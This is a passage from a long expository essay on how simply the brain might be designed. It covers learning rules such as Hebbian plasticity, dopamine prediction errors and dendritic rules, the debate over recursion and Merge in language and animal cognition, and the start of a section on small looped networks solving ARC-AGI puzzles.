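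The formula also cannot apply to the whole brain. With 37 inputs it requires about 137 billion cliques, more than the number of neurons in a human brain. Tsien could reply that each circuit handles only a few inputs, but the theory would then have to explain which inputs go to which circuit, which would be a large part of the wiring.

### When the layout does the work

The layout of an artificial network can contribute a lot even with almost no training of its weights. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) gave every connection in a network the same weight and searched for layouts that performed well whatever that weight was. The search began with very small networks and repeatedly added units and connections or changed how a unit responded. It found small networks that performed several control tasks without weight training. On handwritten digits, the method reached about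 92% accuracy, roughly the same as a simple trained classifier.

These networks are close to the opposite of a reservoir, in which the layout is random and a trained readout makes it useful. Their weights can't be very random either. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) notes that Gaier and Ha had no success when each connection had its own random weight.

The same paper describes a method that uses separate random weights. It gives every connection in a large random network a score and keeps only the highest-scoring ones, adjusting the scores during training while the weights stay fixed. One network selected this way matched a fully trained network on a standard test of recognising photographs. Selecting connections is still learning, since a choice of half a million connections out of a million can store nearly a million bits. Brains also remove many synapses as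 they develop, so even if the strengths of the surviving synapses looked random, the brain could have stored a lot of information through which synapses it kept.

Random connections in a brain are therefore not enough to show that its design is simple. There is good evidence that the last step in wiring the fly's mushroom body is random, after development has determined which cells can meet, and partial evidence for randomness in the cerebellum. In the adult cortex, connections between excitatory neurons aren't random, because they follow the like-to-like pattern. The cortex's fine connections may still begin with little order, as hypothesis B predicts, but no one has yet mapped a newborn's cortex in enough detail to know.

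## How many learning rules the brain uses

If the fine connections of the cortex do begin with little order, learning has to supply the rest by changing the right connections. In 1961 Minsky called the problem of working out which ones to change the credit-assignment problem. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* gives the example of a cook who hears "great dinner!" from a guest and has to guess which parts of the meal to repeat.

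A brain has the same problem with about 100 trillion synapses. Testing each one once, at one per second, would take about 3 million years. Gradient descent avoids this search by calculating from one error how every weight should change. But a synapse can respond only to signals that reach it, mainly the activity of the two cells it connects and the chemicals around it. Theories of learning in the brain differ mostly in how information about an error reaches the synapse.

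### Hebb's rule and the timing of pulses

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* gives the usual summary, "neurons that fire together, wire together." In its simplest form:

change in w = η × x × y

Here x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell and η is the learning rate. Suppose w = 0.4, x = 1, η = 0.1 and y = w × x = 0.4. The weight then rises by 0.04 to 0.44. Next time the receiving cell responds more strongly, so the weight rises to 0.484, and it keeps growing by 10% each time. Nothing in the formula stops this growth, so practical versions add a limit.

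The order of the pulses can matter too. Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo (1998) stimulated pairs of rat neurons in a dish. A synapse strengthened if the sending cell fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakened if it fired shortly afterwards. The standard formula for this spike-timing-dependent plasticity is:

change in w = +A × e^(−t/τ) if the sending cell fires first

change in w = −A × e^(−t/τ) if the receiving cell fires first

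Here t is the gap between the pulses, A is the largest possible change, and τ is about 20 milliseconds. If A = 0.01 and t = 10 milliseconds, a weight of 0.4 goes up to 0.406 or down to 0.394.

These changes are real, but *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* cautions that the evidence for lasting changes comes mainly from brain slices and precisely repeated stimulation. Neural activity in a living animal is far more variable.

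Neither formula includes anything about success. An animal that keeps making the same mistake would keep strengthening the connections that produce it. Many theorists therefore add a third factor, m, a signal about how things turned out:

change in w = η × x × y × m

### Dopamine as a prediction error

The leading candidate for m is dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release over wide areas, especially in the striatum. The dominant theory is that dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea to an experiment by Leon Kamin. Once rats had learned that one cue predicted an outcome, they learned almost nothing about a second cue that he added to the first, because the outcome no longer surprised them and there was no error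 to learn from.

Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm from the 1980s, extends this to events that unfold over time. It gives each moment a value V, which is the reward the animal can expect from then on:

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

new V(now) = V(now) + α × δ

The prediction error is δ, r is any reward that arrives, α is a learning rate, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that a tone comes at unpredictable times and is always followed by juice worth 1. All values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first juice produces an error of 1, so the value of the tone rises to 0.5. The next tone produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the juice that follows produces an error of 0.5. After many trials, the tone produces an error of 0.9 and the juice produces none. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

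Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons in macaques behave in much this way. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more for an unexpected reward or for a cue that predicted one, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. Later experiments tested whether this firing causes learning. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons at the time of an expected reward, the rats learned about a second cue that they would otherwise have ignored.

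Part of the temporal difference calculation may be built into the brain's wiring. In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to drive one type of neuron in the striatum of untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and fell below its normal level when the stimulation ended, as it would if the circuit subtracted the neurons' recent activity from their current activity. They estimated from the shape of the response that the discount factor γ is about 0.53 per second, so a reward two seconds away would be worth 28% of an immediate one. This value is still very uncertain, as another laboratory's estimate is about 0.9.

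### Rival accounts of dopamine

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals learn backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal checks its memory for what came before, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The animal can then work out a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

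If a cue precedes every reward but there are ten cues for each reward, the forward prediction is 100% × 1/10 = 10%.

The researchers ran eleven tests on mice in which the two theories predict different results. In one, mice that had never taken part in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the dopamine response should start high and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse, even though the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, they lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. Discounting should have made the cue less valuable, but the dopamine response to it hardly changed.

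Qian and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory as Campbell, found evidence favouring the older theory. They gave mice extra rewards between trials. When these rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the original cue and released less dopamine. When the extra rewards had their own cue, neither changed. The backward-learning model did not fit these results, but temporal-difference learning did, provided the model represented the time between trials in a suitable way.

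That proviso matters because temporal-difference learning needs a list of the situations that the animal tells apart, and the theorist usually supplies that list. A wrong prediction may therefore come from the list rather than the learning rule, which makes the theory harder to refute.

In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar half the time after either of two tones. One group then heard only tone A, with no sugar, until they stopped responding to it. When sugar followed tone A again, they relearned it within a few trials. Another group heard unrewarded tone A mixed with tone B, which still brought sugar. These mice relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. According to the backward theory, every reward that doesn't follow tone A weakens the memory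 that tone A precedes rewards. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at the moment of those rewards, the memory survived.

Temporal-difference models also have difficulty explaining the speed of learning. In Burke, Taylor and colleagues' *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), mice that waited a minute between trials needed 94 pairings of a tone and a reward to learn the connection. Mice that waited ten minutes needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. The models normally treat the learning rate α as a free setting, and nothing in their formula makes it ten times larger when rewards are ten times rarer.

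Other dopamine neurons seem to report errors that have nothing to do with reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of sound was mostly low or mostly high. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose as the mice moved towards the opposite side of the body from the recording, and unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way they would go, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. This fits an action prediction error:

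error = action taken − predicted probability of that action

If a mouse goes left half the time, going left produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left 90% of the time, the error falls to 0.1.

Nine mice without the dopamine neurons that supply this region learned more slowly than five normal mice and reached a lower level of performance. Stimulating dopamine there as a mouse made its choice gradually biased it towards repeating that choice after similar sounds. A computer model could not learn the task from this signal alone, since the signal reinforces whatever the animal already does. The model learned faster with both this signal and a reward prediction error than with the reward prediction error alone, because the added signal turned successful choices into habits. The recordings and the effects of stimulation were measured directly, but the separate roles of the two signals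 are inferred largely from the model.

Dopamine may not be tied to value even in the regions that provided the best evidence for the reward theory. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reported that artificial bursts of dopamine helped rats link a cue with whatever followed it, but did not make the cue itself valuable.

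These findings make it unlikely that all dopamine neurons signal the same quantity. But the synapses that receive dopamine could still all follow the same three-factor rule, even though expected reward, expected action and expected cue are different objectives.

### One event, several seconds

The hippocampus provides better evidence for a separate rule. Its place cells can learn to fire at a particular location after a single pass. Bittner and colleagues showed this in 2017 by recording from individual cells while mice ran on a treadmill. They injected current into a cell at an arbitrary point on the track to produce a plateau potential, a large electrical event that lasts far longer than an ordinary pulse. Afterwards the cell fired whenever the mouse was near that point.

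The synapses that strengthened were active up to several seconds before or after the plateau. In the formula for spike timing, a gap of 2 seconds gives a factor of e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^−44, so that rule could not have produced the change. The cell also did not have to be firing when those inputs arrived. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* notes that this behavioural-timescale plasticity requires no repetition. Its time course is lopsided, which could let the cell start firing before the mouse reaches the spot.

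Milstein and colleagues (2021) found another difference from Hebb's rule. If a cell already had a preferred place, a plateau elsewhere on the track could move that place, because weak synapses active around that time became stronger and strong ones became weaker.

Such a rule solves part of the credit-assignment problem. A mouse running at 20 centimetres a second covers 40 centimetres in 2 seconds, so one plateau can link that stretch of track with what happened at its end. Something still has to determine which cell gets a plateau, and when. The naturalistic review lists strong inputs, reduced inhibition and suitable chemical signals as contributing factors, for example while an animal explores a new place. The plateau resembles the third factor m, except that each cell has its own plateau.

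### Two rules in one neuron

A neuron receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have apical dendrites that reach towards the brain's surface and basal dendrites that spread out near the cell body. *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama, 2025) found that synapses on these two sets of branches change for different reasons.

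*Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which mice learned over two weeks to press a lever for water when they heard a tone. The researchers watched individual synapses on neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the motor cortex. One fluorescent sensor lit up when a synapse received a signal, and another showed the activity of the receiving cell. Basal synapses strengthened if they tended to be active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. Apical synapses strengthened if they tended to be active together with their neighbours on the branch. When the researchers stopped some neurons from firing, the basal synapses no longer strengthened but the apical ones still did.

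The measurement comes from living, learning animals, so it is stronger evidence than most work on slices. But it covers only one type of neuron in one area, and the apical and basal dendrites may not follow different rules. Electrical signals from the cell body may spread less easily into apical dendrites than into basal ones. Suppose every synapse strengthens when it is active while the patch of dendrite around it is strongly excited. That excitation would come mostly from the neuron's own firing on a basal branch, and mostly from neighbouring synapses on an apical one. This single rule would then explain both the observed pattern and the effect of blocking the firing.

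*A novel synaptic plasticity rule for detailed model neurons with realistic dendrites* (Ebner, Clopath and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of a large pyramidal cell whose synapses all follow one rule based on voltage. The simulation reproduced the results of several experiments that differed in timing, firing rate and the position of the synapse. *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation* (Bicknell and Häusser, 2021) starts from the goal of controlling when a cell fires and derives mathematically how interacting synapses should change to achieve it. Neither model shows that real synapses share a rule, but together they make it risky to count a new rule every time synapses in different places behave differently.

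Learning also affects the parts of a neuron differently in other brain regions. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, found that after mice learned to fear a sound, responses to it grew in the uppermost dendrites of auditory cortex neurons but not in the basal ones. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* reports that fear learning rearranged inhibitory synapses on the dendrites of hippocampal neurons and stabilized those at the start of the output fibre. Both results concern where changes happen, so they provide less evidence than Wright's experiment about what triggers them.

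The cerebellum is harder to fit into a single rule. Each Purkinje cell gets a strong signal from one climbing fibre, which is thought to report errors. On the standard account, parallel-fibre synapses active around the time of this signal become weaker, whereas Hebb's rule would strengthen them. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* discusses a competing proposal, in which weakening requires both a random disturbance of the movement and an error signal after it. Existing data on eye movements do not support this proposal. In both accounts, each Purkinje cell gets its own error signal, and nobody has found an equivalent in the cortex.

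### Why neurons probably do not use ordinary backpropagation

A broadcast signal like dopamine tells a large group of synapses that something went better or worse than expected, but not which of them was responsible. Backpropagation gives every weight its own correction. Consider a chain in which an input x passes through weight w₁ to a middle cell and then through weight w₂ to the output. The correction to the first weight is:

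change in w₁ = −η × error × w₂ × x

In backpropagation, the change to one synapse depends on the strength of the next, which may be on another cell some distance away. Synapses mostly carry signals in one direction, so errors would need a separate return path. The synapses on that path would have to match the strengths of the forward ones and change whenever they did. Nobody has found a mechanism that keeps such a copy exact. Backpropagation also requires errors that can be positive or negative, and each cell would have to keep them separate from its ordinary signals. Francis Crick raised objections of this kind in 1989.

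Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) found that the return path doesn't have to match. When they replaced w₂ in the formula with a fixed random number b, networks still learned, because the forward connections in effect adapt to the feedback. In the chain, for example, suppose both weights start at 0.2, the input and the correct output are both 1, and b = −1, which has the wrong sign. The feedback pushes w₁ down until it is negative. The middle cell's activity is then negative too, and since the correction to w₂ depends on that activity, w₂ also falls below zero. Now w₂ has the same sign as b, so the feedback pushes w₁ in the right direction, and the weights settle near −1.4 and −0.7, whose product is about 1.

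The method did about as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits, but Bartunov and colleagues (2018) found that it did much worse on a large collection of photographs. The simplest version is therefore probably not enough for a brain. All of this evidence comes from artificial networks.

### Settle first, then learn

In backpropagation, the weights change first and the network's activity changes as a result. Yuhang Song and colleagues (2024) proposed that the brain reverses the order, in a process they call prospective configuration. Cells first settle into the activity they should have had, and the synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time.

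In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, though it smells the salmon as usual. Suppose the sight of the river drives one middle cell, which drives both expectations, and every weight is 1. Backpropagation with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers both weights on the path to the sound to 0.9. The next time the bear sees the river, the expected sound is 0.81. The expected smell, which was correct, also drops to 0.9 because it depends on the first of those weights.

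In a simple version of prospective configuration, the middle cell's activity moves to 2/3, the value that minimizes the sum of its squared mismatches with the river, the silence and the smell. Each weight then changes in proportion to its own mismatch and the activity of its sending cell, both available nearby. The expected sound falls to 0.92 and the expected smell only to 0.99. The expected smell falls about a sixth as much as the expected sound, compared with more than half as much under backpropagation.

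Song and colleagues showed that such networks learn better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as when they must learn from a single example or when their surroundings change. The networks also reproduced patterns seen in human and animal learning experiments. But behaviour is only indirect evidence about synapses, and nobody has recorded cortical cells settling into a corrected pattern before the synapses change.

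A model by Kevin Nejad, Rui Ponte Costa and colleagues (2025) assigns parts of the calculation to particular layers of the cortex. According to the University of Oxford, layers 2 and 3 predict the next sensory input using past input received through layer 4 and signals from other areas. Layer 5 compares the prediction with the input that arrives, and the mismatch drives learning. This requires no outside teacher, because the next input serves as the correct answer. Large language models learn to predict the next piece of text in a broadly similar way.

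This model would fit hypothesis C very well, because the same circuit could predict sights, sounds or touch. According to the university, it accounts for findings from more than two decades of experiments. Most of those findings were already known, however, and a flexible model can often match known results. A stricter test would be to silence layer 5 while an animal learns. If synapses in layers 2 and 3 still changed normally and those layers' predictions still improved, the model would be wrong about where the teaching signal comes from.

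### Many rules and one principle

Different cellular rules can still serve one objective. A small change to a synapse's weight changes the error by about the size of that change times the slope of the error at that weight, and the error falls if these effects add up to less than zero. Suppose that two synapses have slopes of 3 and 1. If one rule correctly lowers the first weight by 0.01 and another mistakenly raises the second by 0.01, the error still falls by about 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. Blake Richards and Konrad Kording argued in 2023 that any system that improves through small changes must follow the slope at least roughly, whatever its mechanism.

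That argument is sound, but it makes "one principle" a weak claim unless somebody names the objective in advance. With enough freedom to choose the objective afterwards, almost any useful set of rules would count as following one principle.

A brain could use several learning rules and still have a short description of how it learns. Each formula here fits on a line, so ten rules that apply to broad classes of cells would fit on a page. Hypothesis D predicts hundreds of rules, each for a different region. The number of known rules is closer to ten, but researchers have studied only a few cell types in enough detail to tell how many the brain uses.

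Researchers could test for a shared objective by letting a mouse control something directly with its neurons, because they would then know how each neuron affects the outcome. In a preprint, Francioni and colleagues (2023) let mice rotate a picture through the activity of a few cortical neurons, some of which turned it towards a target and others away from it. Signals in the apical dendrites had opposite signs in the two groups of neurons, and disrupting those signals impaired learning. So cortical neurons may receive individual learning signals, which backpropagation needs and a dopamine broadcast cannot supply.

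The next step would be to watch single synapses during such a task, as Wright and colleagues did, and then swap a neuron's role so that its firing turns the picture the wrong way. If apical and basal synapses both serve the task, the changes at both should reverse on average. If only the basal changes reversed, while apical synapses kept strengthening with their neighbours, the two sets of branches would serve different objectives as well as follow different rules.

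## Recursion in language, animal behaviour and perception

Learning rules change a brain's connections, and the brain uses those connections to compute. According to hypothesis A, much of that computation is one small operation repeated many times. The linguist Noam Chomsky makes the boldest claim of this kind, that a single operation called Merge underlies the grammar of every human language.

### Building a sentence with Merge

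Merge takes two items and forms a set. The set is itself an item, so Merge can use it again. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, illustrate this with "bought the book", which can grow into "Ann thinks the girl bought the book":

1. Merge "the" and "book": {the, book}
2. Merge "bought" with the result: {bought, {the, book}}
3. Merge "the" and "girl": {the, girl}
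4. Merge the results of steps 2 and 3: {{the, girl}, {bought, {the, book}}}
5. Merge "thinks" with the result of step 4.
6. Merge "Ann" with the result of step 5.

The sentence about the girl is now inside a sentence about Ann, and two more steps could put that sentence inside a third. Every step uses the same operation, but the process needs memory, because the result of step 2 has to be stored while step 3 builds "the girl". The items in each set also have no order, so a separate process has to arrange the words for speech. For example, English puts a verb like "bought" before its object, and Japanese puts it after.

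Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) proposed that recursion may be the only part of language that is unique to humans and specific to language. Other parts, such as hearing, memory and concepts, have counterparts in other animals. They suggested that recursion might first have evolved for something else, such as navigation or number.

Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) objected that this leaves out most of what a speaker knows. People learn tens of thousands of words, and rules of agreement such as "she walks" but "they walk". Languages also build words out of syllables, but a syllable never contains another syllable, so the sound system has layers without recursion. Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky replied the same year that many of these abilities may turn out not to be unique to humans or to language. That reply protects their hypothesis but makes it less useful as a simple explanation of language, because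 everything Pinker and Jackendoff listed still needs to be explained.

Pirahã, a language of a few hundred people in the Brazilian Amazon, may lack much of this recursion. The linguist Daniel Everett claimed in 2005 that it has no clauses inside other clauses. Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues (2009) disputed his analysis, but Futrell, Everett and colleagues (2016) searched a collection of Pirahã sentences and found no clear example of an embedded clause. Even if Everett is right, the language could still depend on Merge, since even a phrase like "bought the book" requires applying Merge to its own output.

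### Whether one mutation could have been enough

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Chomsky argue that one genetic change could have produced Merge by slightly rewiring the brain. Merge can build infinitely many sentences because it can reuse its own output. They argue that no series of small steps leads from a finite number to an infinite one, so a partial version of Merge is impossible. They also think there was too little time for several mutations, because Merge had to spread within the roughly 100,000 years before modern humans left Africa.

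Martins and Boeckx reply that a simple description of what a system does is weak evidence of how many genetic changes it took to build. Nobody concludes that walking upright came from one mutation, for example, even though it is hard to imagine half of it. They suggest that Merge could have evolved in two steps. The first would have joined separate items, as in the example above. The second would have let Merge reuse an item from inside a set it had already built. Reusing "what" turns {bought, {what}} into {what, {bought, {what}}}, which explains how "what" can come at the start of a question and still refer to the thing someone bought.

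Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, answer that each of these steps is Merge with an extra restriction. Plain Merge does both jobs, so a brain that evolved the restricted versions first would have reached the same result in a more complicated way. But they agree that an operation's simplicity does not determine how many evolutionary steps it took, and that many steps must have come before Merge. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* objects more broadly that combining items in pairs, reusing the result and moving items are separate properties of grammar, which Berwick and Chomsky have combined under one term.

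The argument from infinity is also weaker than it seems, because nobody speaks infinitely long sentences. A brain that could combine two words but not reuse the pair could produce "red ball". If it could also store one pair, it could produce "want red ball", and more memory would allow longer sentences. Berwick and Chomsky could reply that a brain that reuses one pair already has Merge and lacks only memory, but then much of the difference between people and other apes might be memory, which can grow gradually.

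De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, calculated how likely a single large mutation is. If people with a mutation have on average 1 + s times as many children as others, s measures its advantage. The model has two parts, which come down to roughly this:

share of helpful mutations with an advantage of at least s = e^(−30s)

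chance that a new mutation spreads to everyone = 1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

By the formulas, a mutation with an advantage of 0.1, or 10% more children, has a 5% chance of arising and a 9% chance of spreading once it exists. For an advantage of 1, or twice as many children, the chances are about one in 10 trillion and 49%. The larger mutation is therefore about five times as likely to spread, but some 500 billion times less likely to arise. De Boer and colleagues then simulated mutations accumulating in a population of 1,500 until their advantages added up to 1. This typically took a moderate number of mutations, and almost every run included at least one with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. Several mutations can spread at the same time, so the shortage of time is not a good reason to prefer an explanation with a single mutation.

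The weakest part of the calculation is the number 30. It comes from a small set of measurements on a virus, which suggested values between 37 and 53, and de Boer and colleagues lowered it to avoid a bias against large mutations. Nobody knows the right value for people. If it were 10, one helpful mutation in 22,000 would double the number of children its carriers had, instead of one in 10 trillion. The model also covers only how much a mutation helps, not what it does to the brain. A single mutation that completed Merge but at first gave its carriers only 10% more children would be quite ordinary by these formulas. So the calculation is strong evidence against one sudden, enormous advantage, but much weaker evidence against a small last step to Merge.

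### Brackets for monkeys, children and crows

If only humans are capable of recursion, other animals should fail at tasks that require it. Early experiments tested whether animals could recognise sequences such as AABB, but an animal can do that without recursion, by checking that there are as many Bs as As. Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, used brackets instead, because each opening bracket has its own closing bracket.

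Participants learned to touch four brackets in the order { ( ) } and then another four in the order { [ ] }. In the test, they saw the two inner pairs together for the first time and could touch the brackets in any order without being marked wrong. Two of the 24 possible orders, ( [ ] ) and [ ( ) ], put one pair inside the other, so random touching would produce a nested order 8% of the time. Someone who had learned only that opening brackets come early would produce crossed orders such as ( [ ) ] as often as nested ones.

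American adults nested the pairs in 93% of trials. Adults from the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia, did so in 63%, and American children aged three to five in 43%. Three rhesus monkeys nested them in 26% but crossed them slightly more often, so they had probably learned only the positions. After training on two more lists, the monkeys nested the pairs 49 times and crossed them 19 times. One of the three still placed the pairs side by side.

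In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), Liao, Brecht and colleagues gave two crows the same task. The crows nested the pairs in 80 of 212 trials and crossed them in 38, without the extra training the monkeys had needed. They then learned sequences of three pairs and took tests with new combinations. They nested all three pairs in 43% of their complete responses, compared with less than 1% expected from random pecking.

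In *Sequences and animal intelligence*, Lind and Jon-And (2025) describe a simpler explanation, proposed by Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot. The closing brackets had borders, so an animal could learn to leave bordered symbols until last. It could also learn from training that ] always came straight after [. In the test, it would first pick the two symbols without borders, perhaps ( and then [. It would then pick ] because of the learned link, leaving ) for last, and so produce a nested sequence without using recursion.

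Liao and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the tests with three pairs, because some of those tests contained no pair whose two brackets the crows had learned to peck in succession. Their description of the training casts doubt on this claim. Four of the six pairs had been the inner pair of some training list, including lists from the earlier experiments, so any set of three pairs contained at least one that the crows had learned to peck in succession. A crow could peck the three opening brackets, ending with the one from that pair, then peck its closing bracket and guess the order of the last two, which it would get right half the time.

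The best evidence against Rey and Fagot comes from one of the monkeys, Beyoncé. With completely new brackets, which she could not have learned to link, she gave 50 responses that were either nested or crossed, and 34 of them were nested. The other two monkeys did no better than chance. But Beyoncé could have followed a fixed rule for four symbols, such as "two openers, then the partner of the last one, then whatever is left". Chomsky told the *Wall Street Journal* that neither study convinced him, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

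Even in people, the task may not measure the kind of recursion used in sentences. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, trained 100 adults to click on pairs of shapes, half of them in nested orders and half in crossed ones. A computer would normally handle nesting with a stack, a memory that returns the latest item first. If people did the same, nested orders should be easier than crossed ones, and each click in the second half should take about equally long. But nested orders were harder to learn, and the clicks in the second half started slowly and got faster, as they would if people stored the items in their original order and searched from the beginning each time. Reversing four items this way takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 steps, with the longest search first.

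In "the cat the dog chased ran", the inner clause also identifies which cat ran, whereas the brackets in a row don't describe one another. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that animals have anything like human grammar, and equally weak evidence that people have an operation that animals lack.

People clearly have a better memory for order than other animals. An analysis of more than 100 experiments, cited by Lind and Jon-And, suggests that animals remember a sequence as a collection of fading traces, with the latest the strongest, rather than as an exact list. Remembering exact order is demanding, because 100 possible signals make 10 billion sequences of five, and an animal would have to work out which of them matter. An ancestor with a slightly better memory for order could have benefited a little, even without a new operation.

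### Recognising an object in several passes

Iteration needs less memory than recursion, and some of the clearest evidence that brains use iteration comes from vision. Kar and colleagues (2019) found hundreds of images in which monkeys recognised the object but artificial networks that pass signals forward only once often did not. They then recorded neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Activity that identified the object appeared about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for others that the monkeys recognised equally well.

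Ordinary one-pass networks predicted the later activity poorly. Networks with feedback loops predicted it better, and so did one-pass networks with many more layers. A loop can therefore replace extra layers while using fewer connections, because running one circuit three times takes a third as many connections as building three copies of it.

A delay alone does not show that the signals went round a loop. Kar and DiCarlo (2021) tested this by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex with a drug. Late activity in the inferior temporal cortex became less informative, and the monkeys had particular trouble with the images that normally took longer. So some of the extra processing depends on signals from elsewhere in the brain. But 30 milliseconds allows only about three steps from one neuron to the next. Artificial networks that run in a loop can repeat a step many more times, and nobody has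 shown that a brain solves a hard problem by repeating one visual operation hundreds of times.

### One sequencer or several circuits

In Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the neurophysiologist William Calvin suggests a different common core, a single facility for putting things in order that serves language, planned hand movements, music and dance. Throwing may have driven its evolution. A throw takes less than an eighth of a second, too little time for the brain to correct it, so the brain has to plan the whole sequence of muscle movements in advance. Calvin calculates that when a target is twice as far away, the time window in which the hand must let go is eight times shorter. Averaging over noisy neurons improves timing only with the square root of their number, so the throw would need 8² = 64 times as many. Those neurons could then have helped to plan sentences.

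His evidence is that stroke patients who lose language often also have difficulty with unfamiliar sequences of hand movements, and that electrical stimulation suggests a shared area for sequences of sounds and mouth movements. But a stroke can damage two neighbouring circuits at once, and some patients have one problem without the other. *The language faculty that wasn't* also traces recursion in language to general sequence learning, but argues that people acquire it one construction at a time. That would explain why most people can't follow Minsky's sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog. Merge alone would allow any number of clauses, so its supporters have to attribute the difficulty to limited memory.

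Varley and colleagues (2005) found evidence against a single core for language and mathematics. They studied three patients whose brain damage had severely impaired their grammar. The patients had trouble telling who did what to whom in a sentence, but all three could still solve calculations with brackets, in which one operation sits inside another. If one recursive circuit served both abilities, the damage should have affected both.

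People also use nested rules for space. *The language of geometry* reports that adults, preschool children and members of the Munduruku, an Amazonian people, predicted where a dot would appear next on an octagon by combining rotations and symmetries into larger patterns. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposes that several distinct circuits handle nested structures in language, mathematics and music. He suggests that such structures may have first appeared in specialized circuits, such as those for spatial reasoning, and later been used for language. *Cognitive representation of “musical fractals”* notes that a piece of music or a building can have a recursive form without people mentally representing it as recursive, so fewer domains have real evidence of recursive representation than have been proposed.

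On this evidence, recursion is more likely to be one of several capacities than the core of human thought, and more than one circuit seems to have it. That would count against a version of hypothesis A in which a single recursive operation explains intelligence. It would be a much smaller problem for hypothesis C, because copies of one learning circuit could each learn to handle nested structures from different material, and damage to one copy would leave the others working.

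## What small networks that run in a loop can do

Under hypothesis A, intelligence comes from a small process that repeats. If that is right, a small artificial network should be able to solve harder problems by running longer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this by comparing small networks with large language models on logic puzzles. The networks were tens of thousands of times smaller than some of the language models.

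### The puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each task usually has about three pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid, for example by extending a green line until it meets a red one. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with two attempts to get every cell right. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), every task has a different rule, and the tasks assume only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, that children usually have by the age of four. Two people who took the original private test scored 97% and 98%. The tasks in ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, are more complex, but at least two members of the public solved each one.

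Sudoku-Extreme consists of very hard 9 × 9 Sudokus. A network trains on 1,000 of them and is tested on about 423,000 others, and an answer counts only if all 81 cells are right. Solving these puzzles often requires trying a digit, working out what follows and going back if that leads to a contradiction. A third test, Maze-Hard, asks for the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. For all three tests, researchers enlarge the small training sets with altered copies, such as rotated grids or Sudokus with the digits swapped.

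### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters and a design inspired by the brain. It has a slow module meant for planning and a fast one for detailed work. The fast module updates several times for each update of the slow one, and then the cycle repeats.

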